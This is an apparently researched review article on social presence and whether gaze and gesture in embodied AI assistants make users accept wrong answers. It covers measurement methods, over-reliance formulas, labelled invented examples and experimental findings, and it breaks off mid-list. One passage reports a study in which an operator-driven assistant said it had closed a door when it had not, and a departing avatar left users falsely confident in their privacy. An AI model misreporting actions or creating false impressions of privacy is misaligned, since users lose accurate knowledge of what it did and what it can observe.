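# Social presence and embodied AI assistants: do gaze and gesture make users accept wrong answers?

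## What are social presence and over-reliance, and how is each measured?

Social presence is the sense of being with another person, or with a person-like partner, during a mediated interaction such as a telephone call, a video meeting or a conversation with software. The idea comes from British research in the 1970s on how telephone calls differ from face-to-face meetings. It has a new use now that AI companies offer embodied assistants, which have a face or body that can look, move and gesture. A user who feels that somebody is there may trust the assistant more, and may then accept more of its wrong answers.

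Several companies gave their assistants faces in 2026. In November, Meta began rolling out a talking avatar for its AI agent Muse. According to Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026), the avatar's expressions and gestures match the tone of the conversation, and users can choose voice alone, an avatar beside the conversation or a full-screen face. Google aimed its avatars at customer service. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, advertise "near real-time visual presence", and McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human*, reports that the figure adapts its lips and facial expressions as it switches between 97 languages. OpenAI unveiled agents called Dots with optional cartoon characters, according to Sataua (2026) in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*. Microsoft, by contrast, retired Mico, the animated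 companion to its Copilot assistant's voice mode, as a core feature in August after ten months, according to Bishop (2026) in *Farewell, Mico*.

### A theory about telephones and meetings

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set out social presence theory in their 1976 book, *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications*. The British Post Office, which then ran the telephone network, funded the research because it wanted to know how customers felt about different ways of communicating.

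The concept of social presence builds on two earlier ideas about conversation, intimacy and immediacy. Michael Argyle and Janet Dean defined intimacy by behaviour an observer can see, including how much two people look at each other, how close they stand and how much they smile. They argued that people compensate for more of one behaviour with less of another. For example, strangers who have to stand too close in a crowded lift look at the floor. Morton Wiener and Albert Mehrabian used immediacy to describe the psychological distance a speaker puts between themselves and the listener. Eye contact shortens that distance, and so can wording. "We ought to talk about this" is more immediate than "you ought to look into that".

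Short and colleagues defined social presence as the salience of the other person in a mediated conversation, and of the relationship between the speakers. Salience here means how much the other party stands out as a person. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, explain that social presence has two components, intimacy (the feeling of connection) and immediacy (the felt distance), and that both depend on cues such as facial expression, voice, gesture and appearance. Media differ in how many of these cues they carry. A telephone carries tone of voice but no visible cues, and a letter carries neither. Short and colleagues therefore called social presence a "quality of the medium itself", and ranked media on a single scale with face-to-face conversation at the top and written text at the bottom.

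They concluded that a medium works when it has as much presence as the task needs, not that more presence is always better. Confirming a delivery date needs very little, while settling a quarrel needs a great deal.

Argyle had also described what non-verbal cues (signals other than words, here mainly gaze, gesture, facial expression and posture) do in a conversation. Gaze and nods show that each party is attending to the other. Eye movements help to settle whose turn it is to speak, and the listener's reactions let the speaker judge how the message is being received. Meta wants the same effect from the Muse avatar, which reacts while the user is talking "so you can tell it's following along". But a person's nod is at least weak evidence of understanding because the same mind does the listening and the nodding. An animation system produces the avatar's nod, which may or may not be related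 to the quality of the answer that follows.

### From the medium to the user

The 1976 claim is easy to test. If the medium changes while the people and the task stay the same, presence should rise or fall as the ranking predicts. Richard Daft and Robert Lengel made a similar prediction in the 1980s with media richness theory, which ranks media by how quickly they allow feedback, how many cues they carry, how varied their language is and how personal they can be.

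The results partly support the ranking. Oh and colleagues collected 233 findings from 152 studies of what raises or lowers social presence. Nine of the comparisons they list were between text and voice, video or an avatar. People felt less presence with text in seven of these, and one found no difference. In the other, voice produced less presence than text, depending on how involved people were with the product under discussion. This is decent support for the bottom of the ranking, although a count like this gives small studies the same weight as large ones. The results don't support the ranking higher up, since all five listed studies that compared a desktop screen with a virtual reality headset found no difference in social presence.

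Findings like these make it useful to separate a system's technical capacity, which Oh and colleagues call "immersion", from what the user feels, which they call "presence". Engineers can measure immersion in frame rate or field of view. Oh and colleagues also distinguish social presence from telepresence, the feeling of being in the displayed place, and from self-presence, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. Someone on an empty virtual beach, for example, can feel strong telepresence but no social presence.

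Many researchers now define social presence as the "sense of being with another", a definition from Frank Biocca and colleagues. Biocca added that it depends on how easily one seems to gain access to the other's intelligence and intentions. Charlotte Gunawardena, who studied online classrooms, had argued in 1995 that social presence is subjective but depends on objective qualities of the medium, which is probably the fairest short statement of the position.

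If presence is a perception rather than a property of the medium, giving an AI assistant a face doesn't automatically add presence. The face may have no benefit, or it may irritate users. Many Microsoft Office users, for example, found its animated paperclip, Clippy, more annoying than helpful. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular gaze or gesture makes an artificial partner feel more present.

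Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, objected to the ranking itself. Walther argued in 1992 that people want to know whom they are dealing with, and when they can't see a face, they use other cues, such as word choice and how long a reply takes. Text provides this information slowly, but given enough messages, people who only write to each other can become as close as people who meet. Walther called this social information processing theory and later extended it into the hyperpersonal model, in which people who write can sometimes become closer than people who meet because they can choose carefully which sides of themselves to show.

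Both of Walther's theories are compatible with differences between media. Oh and colleagues point out that the technology probably influences how much presence people feel when they have only a short time or a narrow task. That qualification deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a typical experiment on embodied assistants is such a situation. In a half-hour session, the avatar has an immediate advantage, and users don't have time to develop a similar sense of presence through text. Someone who has typed to the same chatbot every day for a year is much closer to the people Walther described. By then, a difference found in the laboratory may have disappeared or grown, and we can't tell which from half-hour sessions.

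### When the partner is a computer

Short, Williams and Christie had in mind communication between people. In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber extended the idea to machines with five experiments, published as *Computers Are Social Actors*. In the best known of them, a computer tutored participants, who then rated its performance on either the same computer or a different one. Those who used the same computer gave more favorable ratings, much as people soften their opinion of a teacher when the teacher asks for it.

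Nass and colleagues concluded from such results that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are human. The absence of that belief distinguishes this behaviour from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. The participants were experienced users who, if asked, would have denied that a desktop machine has feelings. Nass and Youngme Moon later explained the behaviour as mindlessness. When a machine uses words, responds to the user and fills a role that people usually fill, such as tutor, it triggers a social habit before the user has thought about whether the habit makes sense.

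The thesis makes worries about faces more credible, since people may defer to an assistant for social reasons even when they know it is software. But the computer in the politeness experiment had no face. If people were polite to a bare screen, they should respond more socially to a chatbot that writes fluent sentences in the first person, and an avatar could only add to an effect that already exists. An experiment that compares an embodied assistant with text chat is therefore comparing two social partners, and a small difference between them would not show that social influence is small.

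The effect may also wear off. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated them as social partners. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat technology this way only while it is new to them. If so, studies from 2026 would overstate how much talking avatars will influence people once they are common.

The computers-are-social-actors thesis is also hard to reconcile with the definition of social presence. Oh and colleagues say that social presence requires a partner that appears sentient, but Nass's participants were polite to computers that did not appear sentient to them. A machine might therefore influence people socially even when they report no presence, which is a problem for anyone who measures presence by self-report.

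### Asking people how present a partner felt

Researchers usually measure social presence with a questionnaire. Participants fill it in after the interaction, and the researcher averages their answers into a score. Short and colleagues had people rate a medium on seven-point scales between opposites such as cold and warm, impersonal and personal, or unsociable and sociable.

Later questionnaires consist mostly of statements that respondents agree or disagree with, and the subjects of these statements vary considerably. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues wrote a short set for virtual reality, in which participants rate whether they perceive another person in the room with them and whether that person seems conscious and alive. Participants also rate whether they often think that the person is not real, an item on which agreement indicates lower presence. The six-part Networked Minds questionnaire,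 by Chad Harms and Frank Biocca, includes statements about whether the partner's presence was obvious, whether each side understood the other's thoughts, and whether the partner's mood affected the respondent's own.

Karel Kreijns and colleagues, who study online learning, measure social presence with five statements. One is that in real-time conversations the student deals with "very real persons and not with abstract anonymous persons", and another is the same statement about conversations in which messages wait for a reply. Respondents gave the real-time version a mean rating of 2.90 (standard deviation 1.50) and the delayed version 3.56 (standard deviation 1.21), where a higher number means more agreement. The higher rating for the slower medium illustrates Walther's point, though opinions varied widely. The same people gave their lowest rating, 1.81, to the statement that real-time conversation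 could hardly be told apart from talking face to face.

Social presence scores depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Patrick Lowenthal reviewed the definitions in use and placed them on a spectrum, from the other party seeming real to the two having a warm connection. A cartoon avatar might score high on warmth and close to zero on realness, so two laboratories could test the same avatar and report different results for "social presence" because they had asked about different things.

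Presence measures can also overlap with trust measures. If a presence questionnaire includes ratings of warmth and sensitivity, and a trust questionnaire includes ratings of goodwill, a respondent who simply likes the assistant will score high on both. Some of the correlation a researcher finds between presence and trust then comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

Most of the statements also assume a human partner. When the partner is a language model, one respondent will take a statement about understanding the partner's thoughts to mean that the answers were clear, while another will reject the premise and tick the lowest box. Questionnaires of this kind also miss the habits that Nass described, because people deny having them. Some researchers therefore measure behaviour as well, such as how far participants in virtual reality stay from a virtual person. Bailenson and colleagues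 used this measure on the reasoning that people keep their distance from other people but not from objects.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Concerns about social presence usually rest on the idea that it increases trust. In a study that Oh and colleagues cite, Khaled Hassanein and Milena Head found that social presence on a shopping website was associated with more trust, more enjoyment and a stronger belief that the site was useful, and that these led to stronger intentions to buy. All of these measures were reports of what people felt or intended, not records of what they bought.

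In research on automation, trust is a user's attitude that the system will help them reach their goal in a situation that involves some uncertainty and risk. John Lee and Katrina See gave this standard definition in 2004. Uncertainty matters because a user who has already checked an answer doesn't need to trust the system that gave it. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. One that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 has twelve statements, some favourable, such as that the system is reliable, and some hostile, such as that it is deceptive.

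Reliance is what the user does with the advice, such as adopting the assistant's answer. It is easy to confuse with trust or intent when discussing the new products. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, made a prediction about trust when he told Sataua that consumers who meet a cute and friendly character may infer that the agent is "approachable, safe, trustworthy, easy to use". Sataua also cites a Vogue Business survey of intent, in which 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details and only 31% said they would hand their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste. Reliance happens at the checkout, where Muse presents a total and the user either approves it or looks more closely first.

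Users' trust in an assistant doesn't always match how much they rely on it. A user may follow an assistant they distrust because checking would take an hour or because there is nobody else to ask, while another may speak warmly of an assistant but still verify every figure. Trust scores measure attitudes, so a study that finds higher scores for an avatar needs separate evidence that the avatar changes behaviour.

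Over-reliance means adopting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, writing in 1997 about automation such as autopilots, called this kind of error misuse, and called the opposite error, neglecting automation that would have helped, disuse. Heavy reliance is not in itself over-reliance. It is sensible to follow an assistant that is right 99 times in 100, even though doing so leads to a mistake on the hundredth question. The user's ability to tell that question from the rest is what matters.

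### Three ways to count reliance

To observe over-reliance, experimenters need to know which advice was wrong, so they generally plant the errors themselves. A planted error is a wrong answer that experimenters put into the assistant's advice to see who adopts it. In the most informative design, participants answer each question alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia. A participant writes Canberra, the assistant says Sydney, and the participant changes the answer to Sydney. That is one case of over-reliance. The rate is

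over-reliance rate = (trials with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant adopts the advice) ÷ (all trials with a right first answer and wrong advice).

Counting only trials in which the participant's first answer was right keeps the rate from being inflated by people who already believed the answer was Sydney and would have given it without any help. But it also leaves few usable trials. If a study has 20 questions, the advice is wrong on five of them, and participants know the answer to 60% of questions unaided, each participant supplies about three usable trials. An individual rate based on three trials can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so experimenters need many participants to detect a modest difference between a face and a text box. The participants who know the subject best also contribute the most data.

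Some studies skip the first answer and record only whether the participant's single answer agrees with the wrong advice. This is closer to how people use assistants, since hardly anyone writes down a guess before asking. But it requires a comparison group that gets no advice, because some people would have given the wrong answer anyway. If 20% of people unaided say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 50% say so after the assistant does, the advice accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

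When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a user guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, the assistant says 140, and the user settles on 120. The weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Zero means that the user ignored the advice, and one means that the user adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It falls below zero when a user moves away from the advice and rises above one when a user overshoots it. Researchers commonly drop or cap these cases. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half adopted it fully and half ignored it. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009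 that people revising an estimate often choose either their own number or the advisor's.

Weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good. If the bridge is 140 metres long, the user in the example has corrected half of an error, but if it is 100 metres long, the user has introduced an error. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by calculating weight of advice separately for right and wrong advice.

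Discernment puts right and wrong advice into one figure:

discernment = (rate of accepting right advice) − (rate of accepting wrong advice).

A user who accepts all advice has a discernment of zero, as does a user who rejects all of it. A user who accepts all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 percentage points.

### Two avatars with the same over-reliance rate

In this example with invented numbers, three groups work with an assistant that gives every group the same advice. One group uses text chat, and the other two each use a different avatar. Each group produces 100 trials in which the participant's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and 100 in which the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Participants who decline the advice keep their first answer.

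| Invented example | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice (over-reliance rate) | Discernment | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 130 of 200 |
| Persuasive avatar | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 130 of 200 |
| Misleading avatar | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 115 of 200 |

The persuasive avatar raises acceptance of all advice by 15 points, but users remain as good as before at telling sound advice from unsound. The misleading avatar raises acceptance of wrong advice only, so its users become worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because a confident face makes weak answers more convincing, while strong answers are convincing without it.

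An experimenter who plants only errors will see acceptance rise from 30% to 45% with either avatar, and so can't tell the persuasive one from the misleading one. The difference matters to a designer choosing a remedy. If the avatar is persuasive, making the assistant more accurate might be the remedy, since users gain as much from its good advice as they lose from its bad advice. Users get no such gain from the misleading avatar, so better accuracy only makes the harm less frequent.

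The last column depends on the even split between right and wrong advice, which no usable assistant would have. Let q be the share of these trials in which the advice is right. The change in the share of right final answers is

change in accuracy = q × (rise in accepting right advice) − (1 − q) × (rise in accepting wrong advice).

For the persuasive avatar both rises are 0.15, so accuracy changes by 0.15 × (2q − 1). This is zero at q = 0.5, as in the table. At q = 0.9, accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, from 61% to 73%, even though the over-reliance rate is 1.5 times the rate with text. For the misleading avatar the change is −0.15 × (1 − q), which is a loss whenever q is below 1 and comes to 1.5 points at q = 0.9. Users can therefore end up better informed despite a higher over-reliance rate, so long as the assistant is mostly right on the questions where it and the user disagree. An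 assistant that is right 90% of the time overall can do much worse on those questions if they are concentrated in areas where it is weak.

Discernment can be misleading when acceptance rates are already high. If people accept 95% of right advice, an avatar can raise that figure by at most 5 points, so a general push towards acceptance will show up mostly in the wrong advice and look like a loss of judgment. Signal detection theory deals with this by converting each rate to a position on the normal curve before subtracting. In the invented example, the resulting measure of sensitivity is 0.78 for text, 0.80 for the persuasive avatar and 0.38 for the misleading one. It agrees with discernment here, but the two can disagree when rates are close to 0 or 100%.

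Accuracy also does not settle whether the trade is worth making, because some errors do more harm than others. At q = 0.9, the persuasive avatar leads users to accept 27 more right answers and three more wrong ones out of 200 disagreements. That is worthwhile for restaurant tips, but for drug doses it is a net harm if one accepted error does more than nine times the damage that one accepted correction prevents.

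## Do gaze and gesture make an artificial partner feel more present?

Gaze and gesture usually make an artificial partner feel more present when they respond to what the user is doing. A more lifelike appearance has this effect much less reliably, and in some experiments the less humanlike figure felt more present. Most of this evidence predates today's language models. In a 2026 experiment with a language-model avatar, responsive gaze changed where users looked but made no clear difference to how present they said the avatar felt.

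### How gaze and gesture work as signals

Mutual gaze, in which two people look each other in the eye, is a sign of attention, but Argyle and Dean argued that too much of it is uncomfortable and that people look away to compensate. Strangers in public do something similar, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called civil inattention. They glance at each other to acknowledge each other, then look away to avoid starting a conversation.

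The timing of a speaker's gaze matters for turn-taking. Adam Kendon reported in 1967 that speakers usually look away while they are talking freely and look back as they finish, which signals that it is the listener's turn to reply. An avatar that looks at the user mid-sentence invites the user to interrupt.

Speakers can also look at the object they are discussing. A glance at a lamp shows the listener which lamp they mean and that they know it is there. An assistant on a flat screen can't easily do this with objects in the user's room, and even its eye contact is hard to aim. In *Investigating Mutual Gaze in Real-Time LLM-Driven Avatar Interaction on 2D Screens*, Drewes, Dinc and Alt (2026) attribute the eye contact problem to the Mona Lisa effect, the illusion that a face in a flat picture is looking at the viewer, whatever the viewing angle.

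Gestures depend even more on the words that go with them. Pointing picks out an object, and hand movements can show size or shape. A small downward beat stresses the word it lands on, so a mistimed beat can put the stress on the wrong word.

The timing of these cues and their fit with the speech therefore matter more than their amount. If an avatar stares at the user constantly, the stare looks the same whether the system is listening, talking or frozen, so the user learns nothing from it.

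### Responsive behaviour has the best record

The 2018 review by Oh and colleagues gives a broad picture of how often such cues work. Its main table records whether each finding was positive, null or mixed. Sorting the relevant rows by what the experimenters changed gives these totals:

| What the experimenters changed | Findings | More presence | No difference | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
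| Partner visible or not | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 found less presence |
| Behavioural realism | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 partly positive, 1 rose and then fell |
| Mutual gaze only (included in the row above) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 rose and then fell |
| Photographic or visual realism | 4 | 1 | 3 | none |
| Humanlike appearance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 favoured the less humanlike figure |
| Interactivity | 15 | 13 | 2 | none |

Behavioural realism is how closely a figure behaves like a person, for instance by blinking, shifting its posture or meeting the user's eye. Interactivity is how much the system responds to what the user does, and it can be modest. In one experiment, people listened to a virtual speaker talk about blood pressure, and those who could choose the order of the topics felt more presence than those who could not.

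Oh and colleagues conclude that behaviour increases social presence most consistently when it shows awareness of the other person. For example, the Rapport Agent, a computer-controlled listener, felt more present when it nodded at appropriate moments than when it did not. In another example, a virtual presenter made a mistake during a talk, and the audience felt the most presence when the presenter's whole face blushed and less when only the cheeks did.

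Five of the review's seven findings on mutual gaze were positive, but only three of the seven involved a computer-controlled figure. Those three were all positive, and all came from Bailenson, who co-wrote the review, and colleagues. Their participants walked up to a virtual person, in one case to read labels on its front and back, or watched it approach them. None of them had a conversation with it. The other four findings, including the null result and the one where the effect rose and then fell, came from interactions between people. The review is therefore better evidence about virtual bodies in a room than about assistants that answer questions.

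Knowing that the partner is software does not reliably reduce presence. Of 12 comparisons in the review, six found that people felt more presence when they believed a person was controlling the figure, and six found no difference. Four of the five studies from before 2010 found this effect, but only two of the seven later ones did. Oh and colleagues suggest that people's expectations of virtual figures may have changed.

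### Timing matters more than amount

Garau, Slater and colleagues (2001) tested the timing of gaze directly in *The impact of eye gaze on communication using humanoid avatars*. Pairs of people talked over video, over sound alone, or through one of two versions of a human-driven avatar. In the random version, the avatar's head and eye movements were unrelated to the conversation. In the informed version, the system tracked the speaker's head and inferred suitable eye movements from the sound, so the gaze changed as the speakers took turns.

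In 100 questionnaires, the random avatar scored no better than sound alone. The informed avatar, whose eye movements fitted the conversation, scored clearly higher than the random one, and higher than sound alone on several measures.

Gaze can also last too long. When Gary Bente and colleagues had people get acquainted through a virtual environment, longer mutual gaze increased presence. In their next study, with 82 people, presence rose and then fell as the gaze grew longer, and gender affected the pattern. Oh and colleagues describe the longest gazes as unrealistic, which would explain why people reacted badly to them.

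Gaze can even affect users' opinions of the software behind the face. *Gaze Behavior of Talking Faces Makes a Difference* (2002) compared a talking head that followed lifelike gaze rules with one that stared at the user most of the time and one that looked around at random. Only the gaze varied, but users' assessments of ease of use and efficiency differed significantly across the three versions.

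Today's assistants have another timing problem, because users often have to wait for an answer. A person would fill that pause by looking away in thought or saying "hmm". *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared ways to fill the pause in virtual reality. Participants rated the agent as more natural when its own behaviour filled the wait than when symbols did or in the baseline condition. They did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or likeable.

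### A realistic face raises the standard

Whether a realistic face increases presence seems to depend on how realistic the avatar's behaviour is. In a later experiment by Garau and colleagues, published in 2003, 48 people negotiated in a role-play through avatars. As Oh and colleagues describe it, photographic realism had no overall effect on presence. The more realistic-looking avatar felt more present when the gaze was realistic, but the simpler-looking one felt more present when the gaze was poor. Bailenson and colleagues also found, with 146 people, that presence was higher when appearance and behaviour were equally realistic.

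The null results for photographic realism in the table may therefore reflect two opposite effects that cancel out. Oh and colleagues suggest two simpler explanations. Appearance might matter less than behaviour, or the questionnaires might not have been sensitive enough to detect small differences.

In a 2003 experiment by Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca, 134 participants felt more presence with a less humanlike image than with a highly humanlike one or with no image. Oh and colleagues report the result this way, but Drewes and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that humanlike appearance increases presence. *Wait for It* (2026), a study of how virtual-reality agents can signal a delay, attributes a similar result to people expecting realistic behaviour from a realistic avatar and feeling less presence when they don't get it.

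The same problem affects gestures. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Check*, showed 180 people 20-second clips of a figure talking and gesturing. There were seven figures, ranging from a stick figure to a near-photographic reconstruction of a real man, and each participant saw only one of them. The researchers applied the same three kinds of movement to every figure:

- Matched gestures came from motion capture of an actor speaking the words in the clip.
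- Mismatched gestures came from motion capture of the same actor speaking other words.
- Synthetic gestures came from AI models that generate movement from speech.

Viewers rated the matched gestures as the most humanlike on average, but the gap between matched and synthetic gestures was 2.65 standard deviations on the near-photographic man and only 0.88 on the stick figure. The movements were identical on both figures, so the more realistic appearance made their flaws easier to see.

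Viewers thought the synthetic gestures fitted the speech no better than mismatched human gestures did. They also rated the mismatched gestures as less humanlike than matched ones, even though a real person had made both and viewers had been told to ignore the speech.

Realism also lowered comprehension ratings when the gestures were synthetic or mismatched. In those cases, viewers rated the near-photographic man below several simpler figures, including a plain mannequin. The comprehension question derives from the Networked Minds questionnaire, so these ratings are the closest the experiment came to measuring social presence.

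In a separate experiment with 131 people, Du and colleagues kept the body the same and changed the face. Viewers thought the gestures fit the speech better when the face blinked and moved its lips than when it was frozen. The face evidently affects how viewers judge the gestures, which makes it hard to say how much any single cue contributes.

These results need caution because participants watched short clips rather than talking to anyone, and only one figure was near-photographic, so some of the results may be specific to him. Gesture generators are also improving quickly. Du and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which generated movement fitted the speech as well as motion capture did. For now, though, a company with mediocre animation would probably do better with a cartoon than with a photorealistic face.

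### Giving a voice assistant a body

Kim, Boelling and colleagues (2018), in *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?*, had 15 people try three versions of the same assistant. Participants sat in a small room wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. One version was only a voice. Another had a woman's body and gestured but stood in one place. The third could also walk around the room and leave it. When a participant asked for the floor lamp, the standing figure looked at the lamp and tapped a virtual tablet, while the walking figure went over and touched the switch.

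| Mean rating (higher means more) | Voice only | Standing and gesturing | Also walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 3.62 | 4.50 | 5.38 |
| Reliability of the assistant | 3.87 | 4.23 | 5.18 |
| Confidence that it could affect the surroundings | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.58 |
| Confidence that it was respecting privacy | 2.67 | 3.27 | 5.07 |

Social presence rose significantly at each step, but the other three ratings rose significantly only when the figure could walk. A body with gestures therefore made the assistant feel more present without clearly making people trust it more. However, 15 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect on trust.

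The privacy ratings are the most worrying. Participants asked the assistant for time alone, then rated how confident they were that it could no longer see or hear them. The voice simply agreed, the standing figure closed her eyes and put on headphones, and the walking figure left through the door. Participants found the exit very convincing, even though an animated figure's presence in the room doesn't affect what a microphone picks up.

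The assistant didn't do most of the other tasks either. A hidden operator triggered recorded phrases, and the assistant said it had closed the laboratory's main door when it hadn't. Even so, people were more confident that the walking figure could do such things. Whether these cues also make people follow advice is a separate question.

Kim and colleagues introduced the body and the gestures together, so their study cannot show how much the gestures added. Each participant also saw all three versions, which made the contrast obvious and may have hinted at the answers the researchers expected. The social presence scale partly measures whether the assistant seems to share the user's space, which is hard for a voice from a loudspeaker to achieve.

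*Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) reports a later experiment with a health coach built on GPT-4. Forty people met the coach in virtual reality, where it sat in a living room, spoke aloud, moved its lips roughly in time with its words and kept its eyes on the user. Another 20 typed to a text version. Both groups had five minutes to get to know the coach and another five to discuss health and nutrition.

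Lim and colleagues defined social presence narrowly, as a psychological connection. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.16 for the embodied coach and 2.81 for text, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = .032, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the two versions really felt the same). The gap was more than twice as large for co-presence, the sense of being in the same place as the coach, which averaged 3.49 for the embodied coach and 2.58 for text. Embodiment therefore increased the sense of sharing a place with the coach much more than the sense of connection.

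Even the smaller gain can't be attributed to gaze alone, because the headset, the voice and the body all changed at once, and no condition had a voice without a face. The coach's steady gaze was also very different from the turn-taking pattern that worked for Garau and colleagues, so better-timed gaze might have produced a stronger connection.

### When extra cues add nothing

Most embodied assistants already talk, so the practical question is often what a face adds to the voice, and sometimes it adds nothing. In their review, Oh and colleagues found nine studies that compared sound alone with sound and video, and only four found more presence with video. Two of those four gave people a visual task, such as choosing pictures together. The studies without a clear benefit used tasks with less to look at, such as interviews and group decisions, and asking an assistant a factual question is more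 like these. In another study in the review, adding a virtual character to a sunscreen company's website could reduce presence, depending on how interactive the site was.

The experiment by Drewes and colleagues is the closest of all these to the assistants now on sale, because people talked to a language-model avatar on an ordinary laptop. The avatar asked 17 participants general knowledge questions in two rounds. In one round, its eyes took no account of where the participant was looking. In the other, it used an eye tracker to respond:

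1. When the participant had looked at the avatar for 0.3 seconds, the avatar looked back.
2. After 3.6 seconds of eye contact, it looked away for 1.25 seconds, much as a person would.
3. If the participant was still looking at it after that, it met their eyes again.

Mutual gaze rose from 3% of the time to 31%, which mostly confirms that the software worked. The participants' own eye movements are more informative. They looked at the responsive avatar 46% of the time, compared with 52% for the other avatar, and their glances at it averaged 0.75 seconds instead of 0.92. This is the compensation that Argyle and Dean's theory predicts.

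But responsive gaze hardly changed the ratings. Asked whether the avatar seemed aware of their presence, participants agreed at an average of 3.59 out of 5 with responsive gaze and 3.47 without it (p = .527), and ten of the 17 gave both versions the same score. They rated the gaze as somewhat more natural when it was responsive, at 3.41 against 2.94, but this could also be chance (p = .070). Eight people found the responsive version more natural overall, six preferred the other and three saw no difference. Several said they hadn't noticed any change because they were concentrating on the quiz.

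Responsive gaze may do little for presence when the user is busy with a task and the face is on a flat screen. Or it may have an effect that people can't report, as Drewes and colleagues believe. They recommend simple gaze models to foster social presence, although their participants' ratings don't show that the model did so. With 17 participants and a single question about presence, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

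More questionnaires won't settle the matter if people can't report the effect. Ehret (2025) reviewed the existing measures in *Enhancing Perceived Social Presence of Embodied Conversational Agents* and identified a lack of objective ones. Ehret proposes a memory test instead, in which people listen to virtual speakers whose voices, gaze or gestures the researchers have deliberately made worse, and then try to recall what they heard.

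## Why might a stronger sense of presence make people accept wrong answers, or reject them?

People might accept wrong answers from a talking face because contradicting it feels rude, it seems credible, it draws attention away from the answer, or they forgive its mistakes. They might also reject its answers because the face distracts, disappoints or unsettles them, or makes flattery and hesitation easier to notice. The politeness explanation has the weakest support in direct tests, because people who follow a machine mostly seem to think it is right. None of the explanations for greater acceptance requires a feeling of presence, because an avatar also changes how quickly an answer arrives and how hard it is to check.

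### Disagreeing with a face may feel rude

If gaze and gesture make an assistant seem like a person, users may feel they should be polite to it. They may then find it awkward to say "that's wrong" and go along with an answer they don't believe. Social psychologists call this normative influence, which means conforming to be accepted. It differs from informational influence, where people conform because someone else's answer looks like good evidence.

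Researchers can tell politeness from persuasion by comparing the answers people give in public and in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* explains that a person under social pressure agrees in public but keeps their own view in private, while a persuaded person changes their answer in both settings. If an avatar's face makes users agree out of politeness, they should accept more wrong answers in front of the avatar than on a private form, and this difference should be larger than it is with a text assistant.

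*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people's public and private answers on moral decisions. When participants heard answers from other people, 56% of their spoken replies differed sharply from what they wrote on their own forms. When the answers came from an AI, only 0.8% did, or 2.6% if the AI gave its reasons. Yet the AI that gave reasons produced about as much conformity as the humans did, so participants apparently went along with it because they were persuaded, not because they were embarrassed to disagree.

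In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more weight people give a human adviser than an AI one. Sixty people played an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. They saw a symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, and the instructions listed every clue as 66.7% accurate. A perfectly rational participant would give each clue a weight of 1. On average, participants gave a weight of 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to a human diagnosis and 0.87 to an AI diagnosis.

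Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence, though they accept that participants may instead have doubted the AI's stated accuracy. Either way, the extra weight is small. For someone starting from even odds, it means one human diagnosis raises confidence to 67%, compared with 65% for one AI diagnosis. If an avatar can at most make an AI's advice count as much as a person's, users will not defer to it much more than they already do. But participants in this experiment did not see the clinicians' faces or talk with them, so a live avatar could exert more pressure.

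The classic evidence that people are polite to machines has also weakened. In the 1994 experiment, with ten people per group, participants rated a computer tutor 5.6 when they answered on the tutor's own machine and 4.5 when they answered on another. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both ratings were 5.7. Heyselaar notes that people today may assume computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Both ratings are close to the polite rating from 1994, which fits this explanation, although ratings collected so far apart are hard to compare.

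Making AI advisers more humanlike doesn't seem to have much effect on whether people accept wrong answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied the appearance, names and tone of AI advisers and found no conformity pressure strong enough to reliably affect accuracy, though some participants felt more pressure than others. Whether people believe they are dealing with a human may matter more. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. Most users of an AI assistant know it is a computer, so they may try less hard to please it.

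### What a face suggests about the answer

People often judge information by shortcuts instead of examining it. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, described how the design of an interface can trigger these shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. The name stands for four features of digital media: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Applied to an avatar, the steps are:

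1. The assistant has a face and a voice.
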